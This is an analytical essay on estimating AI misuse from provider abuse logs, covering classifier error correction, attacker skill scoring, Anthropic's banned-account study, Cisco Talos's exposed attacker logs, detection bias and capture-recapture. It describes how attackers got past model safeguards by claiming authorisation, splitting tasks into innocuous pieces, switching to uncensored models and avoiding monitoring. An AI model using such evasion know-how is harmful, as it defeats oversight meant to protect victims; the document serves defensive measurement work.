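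The researchers also used a model to judge whether a machine-written description of intent was faithful to the human-written one. On 100 examples of this narrower task, the model agreed with an expert 74% of the time, nearly as often as two humans agreed with each other (80%). But the annotators could not ask the people who wrote the prompts what they wanted, so two annotators could agree and still be wrong about the goal.

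Reviewers can raise agreement by discarding difficult examples. For *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), three cybersecurity experts discussed 300 candidate requests, and the final set has 150 on which all three agreed. Fifty of those are in a category for ambiguous requests, where the authorisation, target or context may be missing. This is a good way to build a test set, but a provider can't discard half its log, so a classifier would probably do worse in practice than on such a set.

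### Correcting the count for classifier error

Suppose a provider wants to know what share of its users are attempting intrusions. Sensitivity is the share of those users whom the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of everyone else whom it correctly leaves alone. Flags come from both groups:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Multiplying out the last term and collecting everything that contains the true share gives

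flagged share + specificity − 1 = true share × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

and therefore

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives it in the same way. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models used as judges and estimates the error rates from human-labelled examples.

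Take an invented provider with a million users, whose classifier flags 0.30% of them, or 3,000 people. With 80% sensitivity and 99.8% specificity, the true share is (0.003 + 0.998 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.998 − 1), or about 0.125%. That is roughly 1,250 intruders. The classifier has caught about 1,000 of them and flagged about 2,000 innocent people. The result depends heavily on the specificity:

| Specificity | Estimated true share |
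|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.250% |
| 99.8% | 0.125% |
| 99.7% | 0 |
| 99.6% | −0.126% |

At 99.7% specificity, false alarms alone would account for every flag. The negative share in the last row is impossible, and Edwards and colleagues explain that such a result means the assumed error rates don't fit the observed data. Sensitivity affects the estimate much less here. With specificity fixed at 99.8%, lowering sensitivity from 95% to 60% raises the estimate from 0.105% to 0.167%.

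The provider therefore has to know the classifier's specificity very precisely. If it tested the classifier on 10,000 harmless users and found a specificity of 99.8%, sampling error alone would leave a 95% range of about 0.02% to 0.24% for the true share. With 100,000 harmless users, the range would narrow to about 0.09% to 0.16%. Few providers could have experts read that many transcripts, and judging by the evidence on human agreement, the experts would make more than two mistakes in 1,000.

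The error rates also have to come from people like those the provider is studying. Suppose 1% of users are security professionals, and specificity is 90% for them and 99.9% for everyone else. The average specificity is 99.8%, but half the false alarms come from the professionals. If professionals grow to 1.5% of users and the provider keeps using the old average, it will report that intruders have increased by about half when their number hasn't changed. Calculating the correction separately for each group avoids this error, provided the analyst can tell who the professionals are.

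Another mistake is to mix units, such as prompts and users. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which applies the correction to faults in customer-service-style AI agents, warns against combining a sensitivity measured for one unit with a flag rate measured for another. The same applies to specificity. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless prompts, and its errors are independent, a user who sends 100 harmless prompts has an 18% chance of being flagged at least once.

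The correction is practically useless for very rare goals. If ten of the million users were spies, the classifier might flag eight of them along with about 2,000 innocent people, and nobody could realistically measure specificity precisely enough to tell that the spies were there. A classifier that flags nobody is no better, because *Catching One in Five* shows that the formula can't recover the true share when there are no flags.

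The provider can instead use the classifier to choose whom to investigate, and report confirmed cases as a minimum. To estimate the rest, it needs a sample that includes unflagged users. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a similar approach to estimate how much content breaks its rules. Pinterest samples risky-looking items more often but gives them proportionally less weight, so the extra sampling does not distort the total. A model labels the sample, and Pinterest checks its labels against the majority vote of three people. But this method is unreliable when cases are extremely rare. If a provider reviewed one in 10,000 low-risk users and found a single spy, that spy would add 10,000 to the estimate.

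### Behaviour over time and the honest tester

A longer record can reveal a goal that no single conversation does. *Magnet* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a login form in one session and code for sending emails in another. Each request is routine, but together the results could make a phishing kit. The paper's detector keeps a running list of the capabilities a user has obtained across sessions and does not take their stated purposes into account. The researchers compared it with two alternatives on 336 scenarios. One alternative judged full responses, and the other selected the most suspicious messages from a user's history.

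Following a user's requests over time helps identify their goal, because an attacker can easily invent a purpose but still has to obtain the pieces of the attack somewhere. It also shows what the user does with the answers. A curious user tends to stop once the jailbreak works, while an intruder goes on to use the result against a target.

Honest penetration testers also scan networks, write exploits, steal passwords and move between machines, often for weeks and against a series of companies. Their employers pay them to imitate intruders, so the better they are at their jobs, the more their records should resemble an intruder's. A list that only grows also counts against long-term customers, because a web developer who stays for two years will eventually have asked for both the login form and the email code.

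The evidence that distinguishes testing from intrusion is mostly outside the transcript, such as a contract, the network owner's consent, or a report delivered to the client. A provider can ask for some of this evidence and confirm it with the client. Even then, a tester may exceed the agreed limits, and the intruder Anthropic described, who claimed bounties from companies they also extorted, would have had genuine payments to show. When a provider can't obtain such evidence, the analyst should leave the goal undetermined or divide it, for example as 70% testing and 30% intrusion, and use those fractions in the totals.

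## Measuring attackers' skill

An analyst who is sure that an actor wants to rob a company still has to judge whether the actor could do it, because skill affects the chance of success and therefore the expected harm. Skill is hard to judge from a transcript because the model does much of the technical work, so well-made malware may show only that someone asked for it.

### Domain, software and AI skill

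An attacker who uses a model can draw on three kinds of skill. Domain skill is knowledge of the harmful activity itself, such as how companies arrange their networks or how to win a fraud victim's trust. Software skill is the ability to write, test and fix code. AI skill is the ability to get good results from a model, for example by giving it the right background and noticing its mistakes.

An actor can be strong in one skill and weak in another. In its August 2026 study of prompt logs that attackers had left exposed, Cisco Talos often judged an actor's ability to run an operation separately from their ability to develop software. It did not grade AI skill, so the last column of this table lists evidence about it from the logs.

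| Actor | Domain skill | Software skill | Evidence of AI skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk-mail operator | Intermediate to advanced | Novice to intermediate | Gave the model broad goals and questioned its figures |
| French-speaking credential thief | Intermediate | Novice to intermediate | Wrote standing instructions for several agents working in parallel |
| Turkish-speaking cryptocurrency miner | Intermediate | Novice to intermediate | Planned a team of AI workers that apparently never ran |
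| Brazilian security tester | Junior to intermediate | Lower than domain skill | Had the model run more than 500 commands |

The mail operator had a system for testing tens of millions of email addresses. They understood how email providers judge and limit senders, and several of the design ideas were theirs. They also questioned a report that all 2,050 messages the system sent had been delivered. Their knowledge of email helped them see that something was wrong, but they lacked the software skill to fix it and left the repairs to the model. The system failed to sign its messages properly throughout the recorded period, and Gmail eventually limited how many it would accept.

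AI skill can partly make up for missing domain skill. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a live hacking contest in which people with little hacking skill but strong AI skill reached competitive scores. People with intermediate hacking skill who were new to AI solved few challenges.

Access to a capable model doesn't guarantee that someone will use it well. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. With AI, they beat expert baselines on several tests, but the models often scored higher alone. The novices didn't carry over all the correct information from the models' answers into their own.

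*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) followed novices in a physical laboratory. AI helped them start tasks and get further, but they did not finish more of them in the time available. Their AI use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the fragments of text that models process. The researchers suggest that the novices may have lacked prompting skill. Another possible reason is that people learn laboratory work better from demonstrations than from text.

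### Signs of skill in a transcript

Since the model may have produced the impressive parts of a transcript, an analyst has to look at what the person contributed. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) shows one way to do this. It covers about 400,000 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale, using three signals:

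- how precisely the user gave directions
- what the user asked Claude to check
- whether the user tended to correct Claude, or Claude the user

By this standard, an accountant who has never used Python but catches a bookkeeping mistake in a script is an expert at that task.

Novices reached "verified success", which requires evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. A software background made less difference, with success rates of about 30% for people in software jobs and 26% for people in other jobs. If attackers are similar, an analyst who judges a fraudster by code quality is measuring one of the less important skills.

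Novices also abandoned 19% of sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Skill and persistence are therefore connected, which is another reason to estimate attackers' traits jointly.

These sessions came from Claude Code's users in general, so the figures may not apply to criminals. Claude also judged success from the same transcripts it used to rate expertise, and a user who writes confidently may look both more expert and more successful. Anthropic compared sessions that had similar tasks, but that doesn't correct errors in the ratings.

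### Complicated prompts

Measuring the text of the prompts would take much less work. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) tried this with 2.2 million conversations from six public collections. Some came from general-purpose chatbots and others from red-teaming events at DEF CON, a hacker convention. They drew a balanced sample of about 104,000 conversations and measured features such as length, variety of vocabulary, readability and how well the text could be compressed.

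They compared jailbreaks with ordinary conversations using Cliff's delta:

δ = P(jailbreak text scores higher) − P(ordinary text scores higher)

Delta is 0 when neither kind tends to score higher, and 1 when the jailbreak text always does. The average across 36 comparisons was 0.016. Only three comparisons exceeded 0.15 in either direction, and the largest was for length, at 0.20. If there are no ties, a delta of 0.20 means the successful jailbreak was longer in 60% of random pairs and shorter in 40%.

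The result depends on an unusual definition of a jailbreak. Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if an automatic score rated both the user's and the model's text as toxic, and as a failed one if only the user's text was toxic. This definition could include someone who swapped insults with a chatbot and would probably miss someone who politely obtained a phishing email. They chose it because intent is difficult to measure, but as a result they mostly compared toxic text with other text.

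They explain the result by saying that human ingenuity limits how complicated jailbreaks become. The evidence for that is weak, because attackers have no reason to write a complicated prompt when a simple one works. In Cisco Talos's logs, actors usually just claimed to be allowed to do what they were asking for, and the model complied. Talos found no elaborate tricks. An attacker may therefore be more skilled than their jailbreaks suggest.

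Text complexity is also a poor way to rank individual attackers. The mail operator, one of the more knowledgeable people in the Talos logs, gave instructions as short as "u do it". A novice can paste in a long, intricate prompt that somebody else wrote. In the most advanced operation Talos describes, a toolkit called Hephaestus, more than a dozen agents each received a narrow task in neutral language. Each task looked innocuous on its own, so an analyst would have to see how they fitted together to recognise the skill involved.

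Some of the differences in complexity that Creo and colleagues found had little to do with who the users were. The largest were between two DEF CON events with the same kind of participants. A change in complexity within one account may be more useful, since it can show that the user has started pasting in text written by someone else.

### Anthropic's 832 accounts

Guru and colleagues' study of 832 banned accounts is the largest published attempt to grade attackers. Automated safeguards and Anthropic's investigators had identified the accounts. The researchers summarized what each had done, then matched the actions in the summaries to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as avoiding detection, and hundreds of more specific techniques.

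The 13,873 actions covered all 14 tactics and 482 techniques. About two-thirds of the accounts (560) had used Claude to develop malware, and 84% had used it to evade defences. The median account used 16 techniques and the average account had 16.7 recorded actions, which suggests that the researchers usually counted each technique once per account. If so, the data show which techniques an actor tried but little about how often. The number of techniques also depends on how detailed the summary was.

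Each account received an AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES, from 0 to 100. The score has three parts:

- **Threat, up to 35 points:** how clear the actor's intent is, their technical sophistication, other intelligence about them and their efforts to avoid detection.
- **Vulnerability, up to 35 points:** how much the model could contribute to the harm, and how risky the interface is. Claude Code and API access score highest because they can automate actions.
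- **Impact, up to 30 points:** scores from safety classifiers, and investigators' assessment of the actual or potential consequences.

Claude graded technical sophistication from the prompts and tool use. It considered the expertise required, the operator's skill, the depth of the capability and whether the tools were custom-made.

Security analysts traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero in any of them makes the product zero. Guru and colleagues added them instead, to catch cases where one was missing or unknown. Their examples are an inexperienced user who accidentally creates a working exploit and a malware author with no known victim. The scores below are invented, and the product is rescaled so that its maximum, like the sum's, is 100.

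| Account | Threat | Vulnerability | Impact | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice who creates an exploit by accident | 0 | 33 | 25 | 58 | 0 |
| Malware author with no known victim | 30 | 28 | 0 | 58 | 0 |
| Extortionist with a few victims | 18 | 17 | 15 | 50 | 12 |

Adding makes sense for deciding which accounts to investigate, since a provider wants to find the malware author before there is a victim. But it also ranks two people who have harmed nobody above an extortionist who has harmed someone. Expected harm is a product, not a sum, so an ARiES score cannot substitute for it. Guru and colleagues say that the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

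### Skill, breadth and risk

Guru and colleagues found that technical sophistication was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (r = 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one). The two share about 8% of their variation, which is the square of the correlation. The number of techniques an account used was also weakly correlated with risk (r = 0.27).

The number of techniques an actor used was also a poor measure of skill. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches drew on 11 months of the same data, and TechTarget reports that fewer than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions in it involved uncommon techniques. A long list of techniques may therefore just mean that the model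 helped someone with many routine tasks.

How the actor used the model was more informative. Guru and colleagues found that lateral movement predicted a high score much better than any other technique.

The highest-scoring actor, a suspected state-sponsored espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, received the full 100 points. It used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, about the same as dozens of medium-risk accounts, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. GTG-1002 differed in the system it had built around Claude Code, in which the model ran open-source security tools, broke into networks, collected passwords and keys, and decided what to examine next. People set the overall direction and controlled the final removal of data. Building such a system takes software and AI skill that a count of techniques doesn't measure. The sophistication grade may also underrate this skill,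 because custom-made tools are one of its criteria and GTG-1002 relied on tools that anyone can download.

### How far to trust the score

Guru and colleagues conclude that technical skill only weakly predicts how much an attacker gains from AI. They removed the sophistication grade from the score before calculating the correlation, which avoids the most obvious circularity. But the rest of the score consists largely of judgements by Anthropic's models and staff, and this affects several of the findings.

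The apparent importance of lateral movement may come partly from the scoring method. Guru and colleagues list it among the activities with the highest risk weight. If accounts earned extra points for lateral movement, those that used it would score higher on average whether or not they did more damage.

Claude Code and API users earn more points for their interface than chat app users, yet the researchers found no statistically detectable difference in risk between the three groups. Either the interface points were too few to matter, or chat users offset them with points for other things, such as clearer intentions or greater harm.

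Guru and colleagues also report that removing the sophistication grade left the top six actors in the same order and barely changed the ranking of all 832, so the grade isn't what puts those six at the top. Skill may still be important, because sophistication is one of four elements in a part worth 35 points, and removing it could hardly have reordered the list.

Errors in the ratings make the correlation harder to interpret. Random errors pull a correlation towards zero:

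observed r = true r × √(reliability of the skill grade × reliability of the risk score)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measurement that reflects real differences. If it were 0.6 for the skill grade and 0.7 for the risk score (invented figures), an observed correlation of 0.28 would mean a true correlation of about 0.43. Shared errors can instead make the observed correlation too high. A fluent, well-organised transcript might lead Claude to overrate the operator's skill and a classifier to overrate the danger. Selecting well-documented accounts could distort the correlation in either direction.

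A more basic problem with comparing skill to a sum is that the sum can hide how strongly skill is related to its parts. Suppose skilled actors earn eight more impact points than novices because they do more damage, but six fewer points for the model's contribution because they need less help. Their totals differ by only two points, although skill is strongly related to both parts. The researchers could check for this by reporting the correlation of skill with each part separately. A better test would compare the skill grades with outcomes that Anthropic did not judge, such as the number of victims who confirmed a breach.

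The study is good evidence that providers shouldn't choose which accounts to investigate based on apparent sophistication or the number of techniques used, but much weaker evidence that unskilled attackers do as much harm as skilled ones.

### What hackers achieved in the Talos logs

Cisco Talos concluded that an actor's existing skill largely determines what they can accomplish with AI. Its researchers found three kinds of activity in the exposed logs. Actors used the model to write malware, to expand criminal operations, or to look for software flaws, either to collect bounties or for dishonest purposes.

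One of the least skilled actors was building a tool for denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a website with traffic. They knew what they wanted but understood little about programming. The model produced a basic version and began objecting only once it was clear that real devices were involved. After that, the actor had to argue for every fix. Another novice hunted for bounties by telling the model to "be creative", without suggesting where to look.

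Hephaestus was at the high end of skill. Its operators combined 15 playbooks for different stages of an attack, and the toolkit could go from choosing a way in to keeping access to a compromised system without human action. It ran several campaigns over months and broke into organisations mainly in Southeast Asia. An apparently legitimate bug bounty hunter also used AI expertly. Their instructions set out which systems were in scope, what each kind of flaw would pay and how to preserve evidence, and the model helped them catalogue more than 40 findings.

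Axios, summarising the same research, reports that novices struggled to do more than build attack tools. These cases fit that pattern, though some of the actors in the middle did better than it suggests. The cryptocurrency miner had modest software skills but got as many as 582 machines mining at once and received payments. The French-speaking thief collected data from 54 targets. The Brazilian tester, by contrast, had the model try about 1.9 million passwords and found none that worked.

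The difference between these three seems to come as much from their targets as from their skill. Most of the systems the miner could enter still had the default password. The miner's case is also weak evidence about AI, because the recovered conversations don't show that a model helped build or install the mining software.

The Talos study has no numerical scale for skill or success, and the same analysts judged both from the same files. A failed project can make the person behind it look unskilled, which would exaggerate the link between skill and success. Talos also chose its examples to show the range of what it found, so they don't show how common each combination of skill and success is. The study is stronger evidence that skilled people build better things with AI than that they do more harm.

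### Whether the two studies disagree

The studies differ in nearly everything they measure.

| | Guru and colleagues | Cisco Talos |
|---|---|---|
| People studied | 832 accounts that one provider banned | Attackers who exposed their logs by mistake |
| Measure of skill | Claude's grade of prompts and tool use | Analysts' judgement of each case |
| Measure of outcome | How concerning the use of AI was | What the actor built and achieved |
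| Finding | Skill is weakly related to risk | Skill largely determines results |

Both findings can be true. Suppose that, out of 20 companies, a novice could break into one without AI and six with it, while an expert could break into ten without AI and 14 with it. The model helps the novice break into five more companies and the expert only four more, but the expert still breaks into more than twice as many in total. A score that gives many points for the model's contribution would rate the two about equally, while a study that counted the companies each broke into would find a large difference.

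A controlled experiment gives some idea of the real pattern. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired 40 people by their experience of penetration testing and randomly chose one member of each pair to have access to an AI coding agent. Everyone had eight hours to attack the same practice network, and experts awarded points for each weakness a participant demonstrated.

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. The median score was 56.5 with AI and 13 without. Without AI, the mean was about twice the median because a few people scored very high while most scored low. With AI, the mean was only 17% above the median, so scores depended less on a few exceptional people. This agrees with the view that AI makes skill less decisive. But the highest score, 158, came from someone working without AI, while the highest score with AI was 135.

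The points also did not capture everything people contributed. When Yu and colleagues ran the agent alone, it scored 76, more than the average person using it, but it never reached a machine on the internal network. Thirteen of the 20 people with AI reached one, compared with three of the 20 without.

Some participants succeeded by overriding the model's advice. When the agent returned a message that it had run out of options, one participant asked it to search more widely and eventually broke in. Another accepted similar advice and stopped. A provider could look for such moments in its own transcripts, because they show the user's judgement more clearly than the finished attack does.

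The experiment used one network and one model. Its participants all had some experience, so it can't show what a complete beginner would achieve. Since the pairs were matched on experience, comparing them measures the effect of AI, not of skill.

### Sophistication as a clue to identity

Anthropic's September 2026 report claims more broadly that the sophistication of an operation no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. The hacktivist who relied on stolen keys, the ShinyHunters affiliates and a state-linked espionage operator all ran AI agents, built their own tools and processed more stolen data than people could have handled manually. The hacktivist exploited a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets.

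Another operation attacked or scouted roughly 50 organisations and found more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment in one month. Two of its operators were undergraduates. An analyst who saw only the results might have placed them several levels too high on RAND's scale of operational capacity.

These cases support the claim about identity well. One team of students is enough to show that a programme of this kind doesn't have to belong to an intelligence service. The experiment by Yu and colleagues suggests a reason different actors' methods look alike. Of the 13 people with AI who reached the internal network, 12 got in through the same application. Two people without AI got in through a network gateway, which nobody with AI managed to do. When many attackers use the same model, their methods may reflect the model more than the attackers themselves.

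Anthropic goes further and says that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. To establish that, its investigators would need to know what these people could do without AI. One of the students had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking, so they were hardly a beginner. The report also covers only notable operations, so it leaves out any novices who tried something similar and failed. Thousands of people may have the same tools, and the few who succeed with them may be unusually able.

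The report suggests that intent now distinguishes types of actor better than sophistication does. The choice of target is often the most visible sign of intent. The hacktivist attacked political parties and published a searchable database of people connected with one movement, while the espionage operator concentrated on Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. Mistakes can also help distinguish actors. A ShinyHunters affiliate who searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys also exposed their own server's address and several of their own credentials. An intelligence service would probably have been more careful, though a contractor might not have been.

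An analyst should record what an actor seems able to do without the model separately from what they achieve with it. The difference matters when an actor loses access. In the Cisco Talos logs, a Spanish-speaking attacker switched to an uncensored model after another model refused to help, and continued successfully. If a provider banned them, the mail operator would still know how to run a mail campaign, but the person who built the denial-of-service tool would be left with a program they couldn't repair.

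## Attackers missing from the logs

An abuse log includes only the actors that the provider caught, so an analyst who grades every actor in it for skill has not graded every attacker. If skilled actors are better at avoiding detection, the log makes attackers as a whole look less skilled than they are. To correct for this, the analyst needs the detection probability for each type of actor, which is the chance that an actor of that type ends up in the log.

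The observation model that connects the log to the attacker population is

n(x) = N(x) × d(x),

where N(x) is the true number of actors of type x, d(x) is their detection probability, and n(x) is the number the log should contain on average. Dividing the recorded count by d(x) gives an estimate of N(x). Statisticians make the same correction for other hidden populations. As *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) explains, the lower the chance of capture, the more they have to inflate the observed number.

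Here is an invented provider's log for six months:

| Type of actor | In the log | Detection probability | Estimated true number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious testers | 900 (76.5%) | 0.6 | 1,500 (59.5%) |
| Routine criminals | 270 (23.0%) | 0.3 | 900 (35.7%) |
| Skilled operators | 6 (0.5%) | 0.05 | 120 (4.8%) |
| Total | 1,176 | | 2,520 |

Correcting for missed attackers raises the share of skilled operators from one in 200 actors to about one in 21. The provider catches 47% of all attackers, but an analyst who applied that average to every type would estimate only 13 skilled operators and leave their share at one in 200. The correction requires a separate probability of being caught for each type. If all three probabilities were half as large, every true count would double but the shares would stay the same, so an analyst who wants only the shares needs only the ratios between the probabilities.

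Small counts add further uncertainty. Even if the provider knew that it caught exactly 5% of skilled operators, a log with six of them would be consistent with a total of roughly 45 to 260.

The model can also be used to estimate how much of a trend better detection could explain. Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33.5% in the first half of their study year to 56.1% in the second, and acknowledged that improved detection may have contributed. The number of higher-risk accounts per low-risk account therefore rose from about 0.50 to about 1.28. If the attackers had not changed, the probability of detecting higher-risk actors would have had to grow about 2.5 times relative to that of detecting low-risk actors. This would be a big improvement in one year, but it is possible if the company had been catching very few higher-risk actors,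 say 5% at first and 13% later.

### Where attackers drop out

A detection probability combines the probabilities of passing several filters, because an actor must pass some to appear in the log and more to appear in a published case. For example, the hypothetical provider might log an actor only after an investigation and later publish a few cases.

| Stage | Curious testers | Routine criminals | Skilled operators | Skilled share |
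|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tried this provider's model | 1,500 | 900 | 120 | 4.8% |
| Flagged | 1,200 | 450 | 12 | 0.7% |
| Investigated and logged | 900 | 270 | 6 | 0.5% |
| Documented well enough to study | 45 | 81 | 4 | 3.1% |
| Published | 0 | 4 | 2 | 33% |

Flagging and investigation filter out nearly all the skilled operators, while documentation and publication filter out nearly everyone else. An estimate of the skilled share based only on the log would be too low by a factor of about nine, and one based only on the published cases would be too high by a factor of about seven.

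Some attackers never use the provider's model. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm that commented on the 832 banned accounts, notes that more sophisticated actors may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. The security expert Bruce Schneier predicted in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (2025) that within a year attackers would run models on their own computers and reports like OpenAI's would no longer cover them. The threat reports of 2026 still describe many attackers, including state-linked ones, using hosted models. The move was therefore less complete than he expected, but those reports can't show how many attackers did leave.

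*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an undated post on sources of threat intelligence, lists three conditions that would drive attackers away from hosted models. Open-weight models could become about as cost-effective, safeguards could become too restrictive, or most attacks could turn out not to need the best models. The last two would probably affect novices and experts differently, because a novice who depends on the best model has more reason to stay than an expert who can manage with a weaker one.

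The 2,520 excludes these people because it counts only those who tried this provider's model. They count as missing only if the analyst wants to estimate all attackers. In that case, the analyst has to multiply d(x) by the chance that an actor of type x uses this provider.

An actor can enter the log for a reason that has little to do with the harm. In two of Anthropic's biology cases, the safety classifier largely failed to hinder researchers working on venoms and toxins, and the company banned their accounts for breaking its rules on supported regions. A researcher doing the same work from a supported country might never have entered the log. The probability of detecting this kind of work may therefore be much higher in some countries than in others, which would distort any estimate of where such researchers are.

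Investigators also need records of the conversations. The platform in Anthropic's first biology case sent requests through a service with zero data retention, meaning the provider does not keep the content of conversations. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, but the operator regained access within days, and the platform's users continued to reach Claude through such services.

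The 832 accounts in Guru and colleagues' study probably overrepresent people who relied on the model heavily, because an actor who asked two careful questions and left would rarely have provided enough detail to be included.

Companies publish findings when it is in their interest, as *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* points out, and the most novel cases make the best reports.

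Goldstein and Sastry (2024) give the clearest published warning about all these filters in *The PPOu Framework*, which sets out a method for judging how likely people are to misuse an AI system. They write that much misuse probably goes undetected, and that any analysis of the detected cases will be biased if the undetected ones differ systematically from them. Drawing on research into databases of cyberattacks, they add that collecting more cases does not necessarily remove the bias. If the invented provider ran the same detectors for five years, it would log about 60 skilled operators among nearly 12,000 actors, and their share would still be 0.5%.

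### Planted accounts

A provider can estimate the 5% in the example by having testers imitate skilled operators, on accounts its reviewers can't distinguish from any others, and counting how many testers end up in the log.

Suppose the provider catches two of 40. The best estimate of its catch rate is 5%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.6% to 17%. At a true rate of 0.6%, the provider would catch two or more of the 40 only 2.5% of the time, and at 17% it would catch two or fewer equally rarely. Dividing the six logged operators by these limits gives about 36 to 980 skilled operators. Skilled operators could therefore make up anywhere from 1.5% to 29% of attackers, and this range doesn't include the uncertainty in the count of six.

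With 400 planted accounts and 20 caught, the range would narrow to about 80 to 195. If the provider caught none of the 40, the range would have no upper limit, because the true detection probability could be arbitrarily close to zero.

The test accounts also have to run for as long as real ones. If testers stop after two weeks and the provider has caught 5% of their accounts, the same risk in every later fortnight would raise that share to 49% by week 26. Dividing the six logged operators by 49% instead of 5% gives an estimated total of about 12 instead of 120. If five people run all 40 test accounts, the accounts are not independent trials, since a habit that exposes one of a tester's accounts is likely to expose the rest.

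*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a related test for a hypothetical developer. It estimates how much safeguards delay an attacker, not how many attackers the developer catches, but it addresses some of the same difficulties. Banning testers mid-experiment would interrupt their search for jailbreaks and make the results erratic, so the developer leaves their accounts open, tells them when it would have banned them, and adds a time penalty. A separate team measures the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks that stop banned users from returning. A provider could use the same set-up to estimate detection probabilities by recording which accounts it would have banned.

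The main objection to planted accounts is that testers may not behave like the people they imitate. A tester can't lawfully pay with a stolen card, use a stolen API key or break into a real company. Clymer and colleagues have experts adjust the results to account for illegal strategies, which replaces part of the measurement with judgement. Testers also have no reason to fear arrest, so they may take risks that a real attacker wouldn't.

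The people who design the test may also imagine the wrong attacker. Goldstein and Sastry warn against mirroring, the assumption that adversaries would misuse a system as the analysts themselves would. They report that in the 1980s, American government analysts worried that publishing encryption source code would help the Soviets break into US networks. The threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide their activity.

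Clymer and colleagues want testers who are more competent on average than the novices they stand in for. This is cautious in a safety case, because a test that overstates attackers' success won't make the safeguards look better than they are, but it introduces an error into a population estimate. Testers who are stealthier than real attackers make the measured detection probability too low and the estimated number of attackers too high, while clumsier testers have the opposite effect. A provider can get some idea of the direction of the error by running planted accounts at several levels of care, though it still has to decide which level real operators resemble.

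### Comparing two lists

A provider can avoid this problem by checking what share of the real attackers discovered by someone else it had already logged, since those attackers aren't pretending. Capture-recapture, which ecologists developed to count animals, uses the same idea. They catch and mark some animals, release them, then catch a second group and see how many are already marked.

Suppose a provider's classifiers have identified 400 actors, and victims and other companies have reported 150 who used the same model. Thirty are on both lists. The classifiers therefore found 30 of the 150 reported actors, or 20%. If they found 20% of all actors, there must be

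400 × 150 / 30 = 2,000.

Statisticians call this the Lincoln–Petersen estimator. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that people have also used capture-recapture to estimate the number of faults in large programs. In the attacker example, chance variation in the overlap alone gives a 95% range of very roughly 1,400 to 2,500.

Some companies already hold suitable lists. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on break-ins investigated by Mandiant, Google's security firm, on activity in Google's Gemini models, and on the group's other research. An actor who used Gemini to attack one of Mandiant's clients could appear in both the Mandiant investigations and the Gemini activity.

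The method relies on matching actors correctly. If the provider recognises only 20 of the 30 people on both lists, the estimate rises to 3,000. False splits therefore inflate this estimate as well as the raw count.

It also assumes that the lists are independent, the population stays the same throughout, and everyone is equally easy to catch (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020, *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*). All three assumptions are doubtful for attackers. The population changes as bans drive some actors away and new ones arrive. The lists are unlikely to be independent, because a noisy, careless actor is more likely both to trip a classifier and to provoke a complaint. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) explains that this positive dependence makes the estimate too low.

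Sun and colleagues measure dependence with an odds ratio, which compares the odds of being on one list for people who are on the other list with the odds for people who aren't. In the example, 370 actors are only on the first list and 120 only on the second. If m is the number on neither, then

odds ratio = (30 × m) / (370 × 120),

so m = 1,480 × the odds ratio. Adding the 520 actors on at least one list gives the total.

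| Odds ratio | What it means | On neither list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Being on one list makes the other less likely | 493 | 1,013 |
| 1 | The lists are independent | 1,480 | 2,000 |
| 3 | Being on one list makes the other more likely | 4,440 | 4,960 |

All three rows fit the two lists equally well, so the analyst can't learn the odds ratio from them. It could plausibly be below 1 if the provider bans flagged actors before they reach a victim, or above 1 if careless people are more likely to appear on both lists. Sun and colleagues recommend choosing bounds for the dependence and reporting the resulting range, as they did when estimating how many people inject drugs in Brussels. An analyst who assumed only that the odds ratio was between 1 and 3 would report a range of 2,000 to 4,960, before allowing for chance.

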